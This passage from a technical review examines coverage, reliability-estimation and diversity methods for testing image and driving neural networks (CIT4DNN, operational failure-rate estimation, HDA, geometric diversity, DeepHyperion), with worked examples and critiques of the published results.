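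Random sampling seldom produces a point in the rarest shell tested, which lies between densities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 and holds about one point in 10,000. For digits, CIT4DNN covered all three-way combinations in this shell with about 16,000 tests in 74 seconds. In an hour, random sampling drew 1.5 billion points, of which 158,000 were in the shell, and covered 88% of the combinations. In the central 99% of the distribution, random sampling also reached full coverage, but it needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN.

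Dola and colleagues then ran the tests on two networks per dataset and counted disagreements. Classifiers disagree when they assign different labels. Networks that steer a simulated car or estimate an aircraft's heading on a runway disagree when their outputs have opposite signs and differ by more than 5% of the output range.

| Dataset | Disagreements, central 99% | Disagreements, rarest shell |
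|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |
| SVHN house numbers | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) |
| Runway images | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) |
| Simulated driving | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) |

The rate rose on four of the five datasets, most sharply on digits. Dola and colleagues read this as a sign that failures become more frequent as inputs become rarer. But the decoder may also produce less legible images far from the centre, and two networks can easily disagree about an image that no person could label. Dola's team checked sample images themselves, without independent judges.

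The classifiers' accuracy suggests that legibility is a problem even in the central region. When two classifiers disagree on an image with one correct label, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. On the original test sets, this limit is 2.4% for the digit networks, 14.2% for Fashion-MNIST and 8.3% for SVHN. On generated images from the central 99%, the classifiers disagreed at about twice these rates. The generated images are harder to classify than real ones, so the counts in the table are not estimates of failures in use.

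CIT4DNN was also faster than the latent-space generator Sinvad, which ran for five hours on each dataset. In one comparison, on ordinary digits, Sinvad found more failures, 842 to CIT4DNN's 671. A second pass with swapped columns raised CIT4DNN's count to 1,339, in 50 seconds total. On rare inputs, CIT4DNN found over 50 times as many failures as Sinvad on all three image-classification datasets, as expected, since Sinvad doesn't target the shell.

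The rarest shell holds 0.0099% of the probability, so if inputs in operation follow the latent model, even a true failure rate of 19.6% in that shell would add only 0.002 percentage points to the operational failure rate. Testers may still want inputs from this shell when one failure can be catastrophic. Dola and colleagues give the example of a fatal crash in which a car's driver-assistance system did not detect a white trailer against a bright sky.

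### Where the assumptions fail

The VAE models the training data, and the coverage calculation doesn't account for the inputs met in operation. If an obstacle detector's training images contain no snow, nothing in training would lead the VAE to learn a dimension for snow, and the filter may reject snowy test images as out-of-distribution. A test set could reach 100% coverage without any snowy images, even if a fifth of the images in operation show snow.

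Latent coverage does not measure representativeness, even when the training data perfectly match the inputs met in operation. Like the neuron criteria, it does not count how many tests reach a region, so one test is enough to cover a cell, no matter how often inputs from that cell occur in operation. Researchers have since proposed weighting cells by their probability in operation.

The assumption of a normal distribution is also only approximate. In Byun and Rayadurgam's experiment, 280,000 images were spread over 6,561 cells. If the encoded images had followed the assumed distribution, each cell would have received about 43 on average and almost none would have been empty, but about 1,080 cells were empty.

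Using only the encoder's means contributes to this. When the latent vectors follow a standard normal distribution, the variance of the means and the average of $\sigma^2$ add up to 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 for every image, the means have a variance of 0.75. The highest of 20 intervals, which starts at 1.64, then contains 2.9% of the means instead of 5%. If the dimensions are independent, a combination of three such intervals occurs about a fifth as often as the method assumes.

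A single poorly used dimension can also make full coverage impossible. In one of the Fashion-MNIST models, Dola and colleagues kept a dimension in which nine of the 20 intervals could not be covered. The model has 15 useful dimensions, so a fifth of all groups of three include this one, and 45% of the combinations in those groups cannot be covered. The highest possible score is therefore about 91%.

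Because of such mismatches, the score depends on the VAE. Dola and colleagues measured the distance between each model's encoded images and the normal distribution. On the same random test sets, the VAEs with the smallest distance on each dataset gave the highest coverage. Scores from different VAEs are therefore not comparable, and there is no natural cut-off for an adequate score. In the main experiments, the researchers chose 20 intervals partly so that no test set would exceed 80% coverage.

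### Larger images

Most of the evidence comes from images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. For ImageNet, Dola and colleagues shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels before training the VAE, although the classifiers took images of 224 by 224. The coverage measure therefore could not account for any detail lost in shrinking, including detail the classifiers may have used.

CIT4DNN's generator did much worse on driving images, which were larger at 160 by 320 pixels, than on digits or runway images. Dola and colleagues measured the share of real test images that had at least one generated image nearby in the feature space of a pretrained network. It was 75% for digits, 90% for runway images and 27% for driving images. A covering array can therefore include every combination in the driving generator's latent space and still miss most of the scenes in the test set.

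More recent work on larger images has moved away from counting combinations. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) uses five datasets, including ImageNet. Its method, LATTE, encodes a real image, picks anchors (images from other classes) and moves the encoded image a limited distance towards each anchor. For example, if the encoded image is at (1, 0) and an anchor is at (3, 2), moving a tenth of the way gives (1.2, 0.2). LATTE then replaces the new point with the nearest entry in a learned codebook and decodes the result.

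The codebook belongs to a vector-quantised VAE, which suits complex images better. It encodes them as discrete codes rather than normally distributed numbers, so IDC's shells and equally probable intervals can't be applied directly. Duan and colleagues report that LATTE finds more failures, and more diverse ones, than CIT4DNN and two other latent-space tools for the same testing budget. In one of their two settings, they count any change of label from the original image as a failure, though they acknowledge that it is not necessarily an error. LATTE searches near existing images, so it doesn't measure how much of the input space a test set has reached.

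Others still use covering arrays but apply them to factors that people choose. LV-CIT, which Guo and colleagues describe in their survey, covers combinations of labels by assembling known objects into composite images. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) applies the idea to systems that answer questions about images, varying the image and the text together. What full coverage guarantees depends on how the tester defines the factors. Suppose there are three kinds of image change and three kinds of text change, each at four strengths. If the 12 image variants and 12 text variants are treated as two factors, two-way coverage requires testing all 144 pairs. If kind and strength are treated as separate factors, there are four factors, and 16 tests are enough. Both suites have full two-way coverage, but the smaller one omits 128 of the 144 pairs of image and text variants. *M$^3$-Test* therefore also evaluates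 suites by the failures they expose on requests that the system handled correctly before they were changed.

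## Searching for failures where operation is likely, from 2021

Input Distribution Coverage (IDC) counts every cell of the latent space equally, but operational inputs fall in some cells far more often than others. A cell where the network fails on a quarter of inputs adds 0.025 percentage points to the failure rate $\lambda$ if one operational input in 1,000 falls there, but only a thousandth of that if one in a million does.

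From 2021 a group at the University of Liverpool built test methods on this idea. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argued that tools that search for adversarial examples direct testing effort at failures that are unrealistic or rare in use. They proposed looking for "operational" adversarial examples, which are relatively likely to occur in future operation. A camera is unlikely to record exactly the same pixels twice, so in practice this means searching regions of the input space where operational inputs are common.

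### Adding up failure rates cell by cell

The group's method for estimating $\lambda$ cuts the input space into $m$ small cells (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*). If $P_i$ is the probability that an operational input falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the share of that cell on which the network is wrong, then

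$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}P_i\,\lambda_i$$

To measure $\lambda_i$, the program draws random inputs from the cell and counts wrong answers, so it needs their correct labels. Zhao and colleagues rely on an observation, which they credit to Yang and colleagues (2020), that in real image datasets two images with different correct labels differ by at least some distance $2r$, measured as the largest difference in any one pixel. If the dog (0.8, 0.1) and the cat (0.3, 0.9) were the closest such pair, $2r$ would be 0.8. A cell smaller than $r$ should then contain only one correct label, so one labelled image in the cell gives the label for every input in it.

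The probabilities $P_i$ come from kernel density estimation, which likelihood-based surprise applies to activations. Here it applies to the inputs. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ recorded in operation, each a single number, the estimated density is

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\Big(\frac{x-x_j}{h}\Big)$$

where $K$ is a standard normal curve and the bandwidth $h$ sets how widely each recorded input spreads its probability. The density at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's size, approximates $P_i$.

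Suppose a network takes one number between 0 and 3 as input, and in operation it has received 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.6. With $h=0.5$ and three cells of width 1, the densities at the cell centres are 0.602, 0.301 and 0.033. The table shows these densities rescaled to add up to 1.

| Cell | $P_i$ | Failures in 100 random inputs | Contribution to $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.643 | 1 | 0.64 points |
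| 1 to 2 | 0.322 | 5 | 1.61 points |
| 2 to 3 | 0.035 | 30 | 1.05 points |

The estimate is 3.3%, whereas the plain average over the cells is 12%. Halving the middle cell's failure rate would lower the estimate by 0.80 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for the last cell, even though the last cell's failure rate is six times as high.

Both factors are uncertain. If the two estimates are independent, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the variance of their product is

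$$\mathrm{Var}(P_i\lambda_i)=\lambda_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(P_i)+P_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i)+\mathrm{Var}(P_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\lambda_i)$$

They find $\mathrm{Var}(P_i)$ by redrawing the recorded inputs with replacement many times and refitting the density each time. In the example, this gives $P_3$ a standard deviation of about 0.03, because nearly all of its probability comes from the single input 1.6. The last cell therefore contributes 1.05 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Recording more operational inputs would reduce this standard deviation, but testing more inputs inside the cell would barely change it.

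### Cells that no recorded input has reached

No operational input fell in the last cell, so nobody knows its correct label. For such empty cells, Zhao and colleagues treat the label that the network outputs most often in the cell as correct. If the network outputs "cat" for 70 of the 100 inputs, the failure rate is estimated at 30%. If the correct label is "dog", the true rate is 70%, and $\lambda$ is 4.7% instead of 3.3%. A network that gives every input in an empty cell the same wrong label gets a failure rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this method fails in regions where the network does worse than random guessing, and suggest paying people to label inputs there.

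Their experiments on small synthetic datasets suggest that the problem is serious. One dataset came from a challenge by Siemens Mobility, in which a network labels points in a square as red or green traffic lights. The closest points with different labels gave an $r$ of 0.004013, so they divided the square into 250 by 250 cells of side 0.004.

| Dataset | Error on the test set | Plain average over cells | Weighted estimate of $\lambda$ | Published 97.5% upper bound |
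|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse synthetic data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

The method assumes that the data are random draws from operation. If so, the error on unseen test points is also an unbiased estimate of $\lambda$. For the sparse dataset, this error is almost ten times the cell-based estimate. The gap more likely arises because the cell-based method underestimates $\lambda$. When data are sparse, most cells are empty, and in those cells the method uses the network's own predictions to judge whether the network is correct. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret the gap as evidence that the networks are robust.

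The upper bounds also look too low. By the stated formula, a bound is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations, but the published bounds equal the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure in the variance column. Either that column contains standard deviations or the calculation omits a square root. If it omits the square root, the corrected bound for the Siemens data would be about 0.9%, still only half the error on the test set.

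### From a square to images

A grid over pixels is impossible, since halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small digit image gives $2^{784}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained VAEs on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 8 and 16 latent dimensions, and fitted the density to the encoded images. They cut the latent space into cells and kept only the most probable ones. The network takes pixels, so a latent cell has no failure rate of its own. The program instead takes many images belonging to each cell and measures how often the network fails when random noise changes their pixels by up to a set limit.

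| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cells tested | 170,000 | 23,000 |
| Seconds per cell | 0.43 | 6.74 |
| Error on the test set | 2.35% | 8.53% |
| Plain average over cells | 10.7% | 23.8% |
| Weighted estimate of $\lambda$ | 3.65% | 23.4% |

Running the cells one after another would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10, but they may contain only a small share of the inputs met in operation. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding cells until they hold, say, 99% of the probability, but don't report how much these cells hold. If encoded digits followed a standard normal distribution, the 170,000 most probable cells would hold less than a thousandth of the probability. A density fitted tightly around the recorded images could be much more concentrated.

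For CIFAR-10, the estimate is nearly three times the test-set error. Much of the difference probably comes from added noise, which the test images don't contain. The method assumes that every input in a small region is equally likely, but images from a real camera vary with light, focus and angle rather than by independent noise in each pixel. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate measures resistance to artificial noise more than the failure rate in use.

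In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, the group replaced the ranking of cells with a random sample. The program picks $k$ recorded images, encodes and decodes each one, and estimates the failure rate $\lambda_i$ under noise of up to 0.3 per pixel for digits and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. With $w_i$ as the density at image $i$, the estimate is

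$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}$$

Failures under noise can be so rare that plain sampling would miss them, so the program uses adaptive multilevel splitting. It draws noisy versions of an image, keeps the tenth that come closest to a mistake, draws new versions around those, and repeats. If it reaches mistakes after four rounds, the failure rate is about $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 versions per round, it needs about 4,000 in total. Plain sampling with that many versions would find less than one failure on average.

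The weights in this estimate are questionable. If the recorded images come from operation, a random sample already contains more of the common kinds of image, so multiplying by the density counts their frequency twice. Suppose 90% of images lie in one half of the latent space, where the network fails on 1%, and 10% lie in an equally large half, where it fails on 21%. The true failure rate is 3.0%. The weighted estimate gives each image in the first half nine times the weight of an image in the second, so the first half counts 81 times as much overall and the estimate is 1.2%. The correct importance weight is 1 for every image, which gives the plain average that the group reports only for comparison.

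On MNIST, the weighted estimate was much lower than the plain average, and its variance oscillated as the sample grew. The group attributes this to a very uneven operational distribution, but double counting would push the result in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, where the density was flatter, the weighted estimate and the plain average were close. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, lowered both figures, but on CIFAR-10 it also raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%.

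The group also tried the method on two object detectors. One, for a simulated underwater vehicle, had to recognise six objects such as a pipe and a docking cage. The other, for a physical ground vehicle, reads five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training improved the estimated reliability of the underwater detector. For the ground vehicle, it cut the detector's average precision, a score for finding and naming objects correctly, from 0.98 to 0.81. The group saw a risk that the training had made this system less reliable, which a test of noise resistance alone would not have shown.

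### Starting from images that are common and fragile

In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used the same two factors in a debug-testing method, HDA. It chooses starting images (seeds) in regions that are common and easy to break, then looks for failures close to each seed.

To measure how common an image is, the program fits a density in a VAE's latent space. Each training image contributes a bell curve whose centre and width are the encoder's mean and standard deviation for that image.

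Measuring fragility directly would use up the test budget, so Huang and colleagues predict it from the distance between the network's output for the seed and the nearest output for an image with a different label. If the network gives a dog the probabilities (0.6, 0.4) and the nearest cat (0.45, 0.55), the distance is 0.15, and a small change might turn one answer into the other. Across five datasets, the correlation between this distance and the estimated failure rate around an image had a strength of 0.56 to 0.79. The size of the gradient of the network's error did about as well (0.60 to 0.75), but computing it requires access to the network's weights.

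The program rescales each image's density and fragility and ranks the images by the product of the two. An image with density 0.9 and fragility 0.2 scores 0.18, one with 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.30, and one with 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.09, so the program would start its search from the second image.

Huang and colleagues found that 100 seeds chosen this way had 3.5 to 12 times the density of random seeds, depending on the dataset. Seeds chosen by distance-based surprise or by DeepGini, which favours images on which the network spreads its confidence over several labels, had a lower density than random ones. Selecting the inputs a network is most likely to get wrong can therefore steer testers away from common inputs.

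### Searching nearby for failures that look natural

From each seed, a genetic algorithm searches for failures. It keeps a population of candidate images, combines the best ones and adds random changes. No pixel may change by more than a limit (0.1 for digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10), so that the correct label should stay the same. The main score is

$$J(x')=\max_{i\ne y}\big(f_i(x')-f_y(x')\big)$$

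where $f_i(x')$ is the probability that the network gives to label $i$ and $y$ is the seed's label. If the network gives the right label 0.7 and the next one 0.2, $J$ is −0.5. A positive $J$ means a failure.

1. The program makes 1,000 copies of the seed with random noise.
2. While most candidates are still classified correctly, it selects parents by $J$ alone.
3. Once most are failures, it selects them by $J$ plus a term that rewards a small average squared change in the pixels. It returns to $J$ alone if failures become a minority again.
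4. It swaps half of the pixels between pairs of parents, alters some at random, and repeats for up to 500 rounds.

The search found no failures when it used the combined score from the start with a large reward for small changes, because the best candidates stayed too close to the seed. About 60% of candidates remained failures when the search used the alternating scores.

Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They compared HDA with the PGD attack and with a search guided by neuron coverage. The table shows results for two of the datasets, with the same choice of common, fragile seeds for every method.

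| Method | MNIST, seeds with a failure | MNIST, FID | CIFAR-10, seeds with a failure | CIFAR-10, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.5% | 0.70 | 100% | 98.6 |
| Neuron coverage | 3.0% | 0.80 | 44.9% | 90.5 |
| HDA | 67.6% | 0.04 | 100% | 65.8 |

HDA's failures looked most like the original images, as expected, because its search rewards small changes. PGD found failures from at least as many seeds as HDA on all five datasets and was much faster. On CIFAR-10 it took about 10 seconds, compared with 709 for HDA and 1,823 for the coverage-guided search. The choice of seeds helped every method, raising PGD's success rate on MNIST from 42.2% to 78.5%.

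HDA did much better than PGD on adversarially trained networks, finding failures from 86.5% of CIFAR-10 seeds compared with 45.5% for PGD. But the PGD tests had about a tenth of the density of HDA's, so PGD probably started from random images, and much of the gap may come from the choice of seeds.

HDA's clearest advantage over tools that use a generative model was in keeping the seed's label. The VAE-guided search of Dola and colleagues and random sampling in a latent space both produced tests that differed from their seeds by 6 to 27 times the limit on pixel changes, so the seed's label may no longer apply to them.

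A failure can be unlikely in use even if its seed is common and the failing image looks natural. Around the chosen MNIST seeds, the logarithm of the estimated share of noisy images that fail averaged about −22, which is typically less than one image in a billion. A failure there adds almost nothing to $\lambda$, however common the seed is. On CIFAR-10 the average was −2.5, so failures could matter if the noise resembled real variation.

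### Whether the repairs pay off in use

Huang and colleagues also retrained the networks on the failures each method found, then measured accuracy on the ordinary test set and on new adversarial examples near 10,000 images sampled from the fitted density. These adversarial examples were constructed so that the original network got all of them wrong. The results below are for SVHN house numbers after retraining with 5,000 tests.

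| Source of the tests | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on new adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 94.9% | 0% |
| HDA | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| PGD | 81.4% | 72.9% |
| Neuron coverage | 85.7% | 38.6% |
| Latent-space sampling | 82.3% | 20.6% |
| VAE-guided search | 80.2% | 16.2% |

HDA did best on both measures, but the new adversarial examples resembled HDA's own tests, since both came from common regions and looked natural. Retraining still lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. If a share $s$ of operational inputs are such adversarial examples, retraining lowers the failure rate only when $86.9s$ exceeds $6.2(1-s)$, so $s$ must be above about 6.7%. Without an attacker, the share will probably be far lower. On MNIST, retraining with the same number of tests lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.3 points, so $s$ must be above only about 0.3%.

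### Whose inputs the density describes

All these methods depend on a probability density for the inputs met in operation. Huang and colleagues fit theirs to the training data and acknowledge that they assume operation has the same distribution. But developers often balance training data so that the network learns every class. If an obstacle detector's training set has as many foggy scenes as clear ones, the search will treat fog as being as common as clear weather, even if fog makes up 9% of operation and clear weather 70%.

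This problem can be partly fixed because fitting a density needs no labels. The group's reliability paper suggests estimating the density from historical data or simulation, or updating it from inputs while the system runs, with an alarm for sudden changes. The experiments with benchmark images used none of these methods.

A density fitted to the right inputs can still be wrong. In the three-cell example, halving the bandwidth to 0.25 cuts the last cell's probability from 3.5% to 0.04% and the estimated failure rate from 3.3% to 2.0%, even though the recorded inputs and test results are unchanged.

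A latent space may also discard information the network needs. Huang and colleagues grouped encoded images into clusters and compared the clusters with the true labels, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The score was 0.57 for digits, 0.11 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.01 for house numbers. Two house numbers that are close in that latent space may therefore show different digits, and the density there says little about which digits are common. Images sampled from the fitted density were far closer to the training images than images sampled uniformly from the latent space, but uniform sampling is a weak baseline. High density doesn't guarantee a familiar image either, since an encoder can place images unlike the training data in a high-density region, just as generative models trained on other images gave house numbers a high likelihood.

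The vehicle studies come closest to evidence from deployment, but they compare the weighted estimate with the unweighted one, not with failures counted on later missions. To check the estimate, a developer could calculate $\lambda$ before a vehicle goes out, then label a random sample of the images it records and count the errors. The Siemens figures suggest that the estimate could be 0.5% when the true rate is 1.8%. In that case, 2,000 labelled images would contain about 36 failures instead of the expected 10.

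## Diversity and gaps measured in feature space, from 2021

Latent-space methods need a generative model trained for the purpose, and neuron criteria need the activations of the network under test. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that testers often cannot see the activations or training data of a network from an outside supplier, so they looked for a measure that can be computed without running the network. Such measures describe each input by the outputs of an unrelated, pretrained network or by attributes that people choose. Testers can then see how spread out the tests are in this feature space, or compare them with inputs recorded in operation.

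### Geometric diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues took their features from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They passed each test image through it, recorded the activations just after its last convolutional layer (512 numbers), and rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the rows of a matrix $V$ hold the features of the images in a set $S$, the geometric diversity is

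$$G(S)=\det\big(VV^{T}\big)$$

Each entry of $VV^T$ is the dot product of two images' feature vectors. The determinant is the squared volume of the box these vectors span, so similar images give a nearly flat box and a low score.

Suppose there are only two features. Image A has features (0.9, 0.1), image B (0.8, 0.2) and image C (0.2, 0.8).

$$G(A,B)=\det\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0.74\\0.74&0.68\end{pmatrix}=0.01,\qquad G(A,C)=\det\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0.26\\0.26&0.68\end{pmatrix}=0.49$$

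A and C are the more diverse pair. For large sets the determinant becomes too big for a computer to store, so the program works with its logarithm.

The determinant is zero if two images have identical features, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. It is also zero whenever the set has more images than features, so with two features, any set of three images scores zero. For larger sets, Aghababaeyan and colleagues recommend the deepest layer of VGG-16 that still has enough features. The score also depends on the direction of each feature vector from the origin. Images at (0.4, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.8) lie in the same direction, so they score zero, although they are further apart than A and B.

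The formula does not limit how odd an image may be. If a picture of television static happened to have the features (0, 1), replacing C with it would raise the diversity from 0.49 to 0.81. The experiments used only images from standard datasets, so they did not test this risk.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared geometric diversity with two simpler measures. One takes the standard deviation of each feature and computes the length of the vector they form. It can favour two tight groups over an even spread. With one feature, the values 0, 0, 1, 1 have a standard deviation of 0.5, while 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 have a standard deviation of 0.37.

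The other, normalized compression distance, uses a file compressor. If $C$ is the compressed length, the distance between $x$ and $y$ is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Suppose two files compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately. If they compress to 1,300 bytes together, they share most of their content and the distance between them is 0.25. If they compress to 2,150 bytes together, the distance is 0.96. A longer formula extends this distance to whole sets.

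To check the three measures, the researchers built sets of 100 images from one class, then replaced some of the images with ones from other classes, adding one class at a time up to ten. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation mostly rose, with some dips. The average compression distance stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 however many classes a set contained, and took about an hour to compute for each set, so the researchers dropped it.

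### Estimating faults by clustering failures

To count faults instead of failures, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped similar failures:

1. Run the network on its training and test images and collect the ones it misclassifies.
2. Describe each of these images by its 512 VGG-16 features plus two more, the correct class and the class the network chose.
3. Compress these 514 numbers to a few dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
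4. Group the points with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that treats each dense region as a cluster and marks isolated points as noise.

Each cluster counts as one fault. If a test set contains nine misclassified images, six from one cluster, two from another and one from a third, it has exposed three faults. The researchers tried over 500 settings for each network and chose those that separated the clusters best. They found between 85 and 187 clusters for each of six combinations of network and dataset.

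They used retraining to check whether the failures in a cluster share a cause. For each of the ten largest clusters on two CIFAR-10 networks, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the training data and tested the retrained network on the other 15%. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. This suggests that a cluster's failures share a cause. The gain on other clusters may come from related faults, though retraining can also change the predicted label of a borderline image by chance.

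The method ignores failures that HDBSCAN marks as noise. For the Fashion-MNIST network, these were 101 of 1,157 misclassified test images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept this because they care most about faults that cause frequent failures, but a tester looking for rare and dangerous failures would miss some of the most interesting ones.

### Correlations with faults on natural inputs

For each combination of network and dataset, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random sets of natural images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. They computed Spearman's correlation between each score and the number of faults in a set, comparing only sets of the same size. This removes set size as a confound, which was present in many earlier studies. The table gives the number of significant positive correlations among the 30 combinations of network, dataset and size.

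| Measure | Significant positive correlations, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-3 neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

A measure unrelated to faults would have about one positive, significant correlation among its 30 by chance. Most of the neuron criteria had only slightly more. Geometric diversity was the most consistent, but its correlations were modest, between 0.25 and 0.39 on four of the six combinations. If scores and fault counts are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.3 means that the more diverse of two random sets exposes more faults about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For one CIFAR-10 network, top-3 coverage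 did about as well as geometric diversity at three of the five sizes.

In unpublished preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of misclassified images and either diversity or coverage. Geometric diversity therefore gives no basis for estimating the failure rate $\lambda$. The researchers argue that many failures are redundant, so counting them hides the relationship between diversity and faults.

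Another possible explanation is that the diversity score and the fault clusters both use VGG-16 features. If a set's images are spread out in that space, its failures will tend to be spread out too and fall into more clusters. The researchers tested a related concern by clustering the whole test set, and found that sets reaching more of these clusters did not contain more faults. The retraining check also suggests that the fault clusters are more than a product of VGG-16, but counting faults using different features would be a stronger test.

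The networks were also unusually weak. The two digit classifiers were right on 87.9% and 84.5% of test images, while similar networks in the *DeepXplore* experiments exceeded 98%. A set of 100 images therefore contained at least a dozen failures on average. For a network that is right 98.7% of the time, a set of that size would contain about one failure, and the fault count would rarely exceed two. Diversity might still help to choose larger sets for such a network, but these experiments don't show that it does.

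Geometric diversity was three to five times faster to compute than surprise coverage. Only 13 of its 175 correlations with the neuron criteria were significant and positive, so the neuron criteria do not simply measure the same spread. In 2025, the survey by Guo and colleagues still listed the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

### Feature maps with readable axes

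A diversity score doesn't show which kinds of input a test set lacks. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) built maps whose axes are attributes people can understand, such as how bold a handwritten digit is and how far it leans.

To choose the attributes for digits, three of the researchers rated images on a five-step scale and agreed on four candidates: boldness, smoothness, discontinuity (how broken the stroke is) and rotation. They then looked for formulas that matched their ratings on 630 images. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, the distance between separate strokes with discontinuity at 0.90, and the slope of a line fitted through the pixels with rotation at 0.43. They dropped smoothness because their ratings of it often differed and their best formula had a correlation of only 0.05.

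Each axis has a fixed number of cells $GS$. An input whose attribute has the value $f$ goes into cell

$$x=\left\lfloor GS\cdot\frac{f-\min}{\max-\min}\right\rfloor$$

With 25 cells and light-pixel counts from 10 to 210, a digit with 60 light pixels goes into cell 6.

DeepHyperion then fills the map by search. It represents each digit as a set of curves. At each step, it picks a random filled cell, slightly moves the curves of that cell's digit and calculates which cell the new digit belongs to. It puts the new digit in that cell if the cell is empty or if the new digit is closer to being misclassified than the one already there. Because the search picks cells at random, it does not concentrate on the region with the worst failures.

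Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion 30 times per map, for an hour each time, starting from images of the digit 5. On every map, it found failures in more than 100 cells on average. On the map of boldness and rotation, it filled over 250 more cells than either DLFuzz or DeepJanus. The axis ranges came from the inputs these tools generated, so an empty cell may hold digits that no tool reached, or digits that cannot exist. The map does not show which cells matter in operation.

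For each cell, they also calculated the share of generated inputs that failed. They marked a cell as failure-prone if this share exceeded 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeded 0.65. With a 95% interval, a cell with five failures out of five would not qualify because the lower end is 0.57, but a cell with eight out of eight would, because the lower end is 0.68. Thin digits that lean left were very likely to fail.

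The search favours inputs close to a mistake, so these shares are not failure rates for ordinary digits in the same cells. Some of the failures may also be false. Many bold 5s failed because part of the stroke closed into a circle, which made them look like a 6 or a 9.

In the driving experiment, which used a simulated self-driving car, whether the map showed a failure-prone region depended on the attributes chosen. A map based on the number of turns in the road and the sharpness of the tightest one had no such region. A map based on the car's average distance from the lane centre and how much its steering varied had a clear one. But a failure here means leaving the lane, so distance from the lane centre is nearly a measure of failure itself. This distance is also unknown until the car has driven the road, so a tester could not use it to choose roads in advance.

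### Combinations present in operation but missing from the tests

A tester can use a map to check a test set by placing inputs recorded in operation on the same axes and looking for cells that contain operational inputs but no test inputs. Set-difference combinatorial coverage quantifies this gap. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) credits the measure to Lanus and colleagues, who compared one dataset with another, whereas $t$-way coverage compares a dataset with every possible combination.

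Let $D_{op}^t$ be the set of $t$-way combinations of attribute values that occur in a sample from operation, and $D_{test}^t$ those in the tests. The score is

$$SDCC_t=\frac{|D_{op}^t\setminus D_{test}^t|}{|D_{op}^t|}$$

The score is 0 if the tests contain every combination seen in operation and 1 if they contain none, so lower is better. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the same formula to test and training data to measure the share of combinations in the test data that were missing from training.

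Suppose a tester of the obstacle detector labels 1,000 images from operation and 1,000 tests by weather and time of day.

| Combination | Images from operation | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 500 | 400 |
| Clear, night | 200 | 300 |
| Rain, day | 120 | 100 |
| Rain, night | 80 | 0 |
| Fog, day | 60 | 100 |
| Fog, night | 30 | 0 |
| Snow, day | 10 | 0 |
| Snow, night | 0 | 100 |

Every kind of weather and both times of day occur in the tests, so the one-way score is 0. The tests lack three of the seven two-way combinations found in operation, so the two-way score is 3/7, or 43%. Snow at night occurs in the tests but not in the operational sample, which does not affect this score. In the opposite direction, the score would be the share of test combinations missing from operation, which is 1/5, or 20%.

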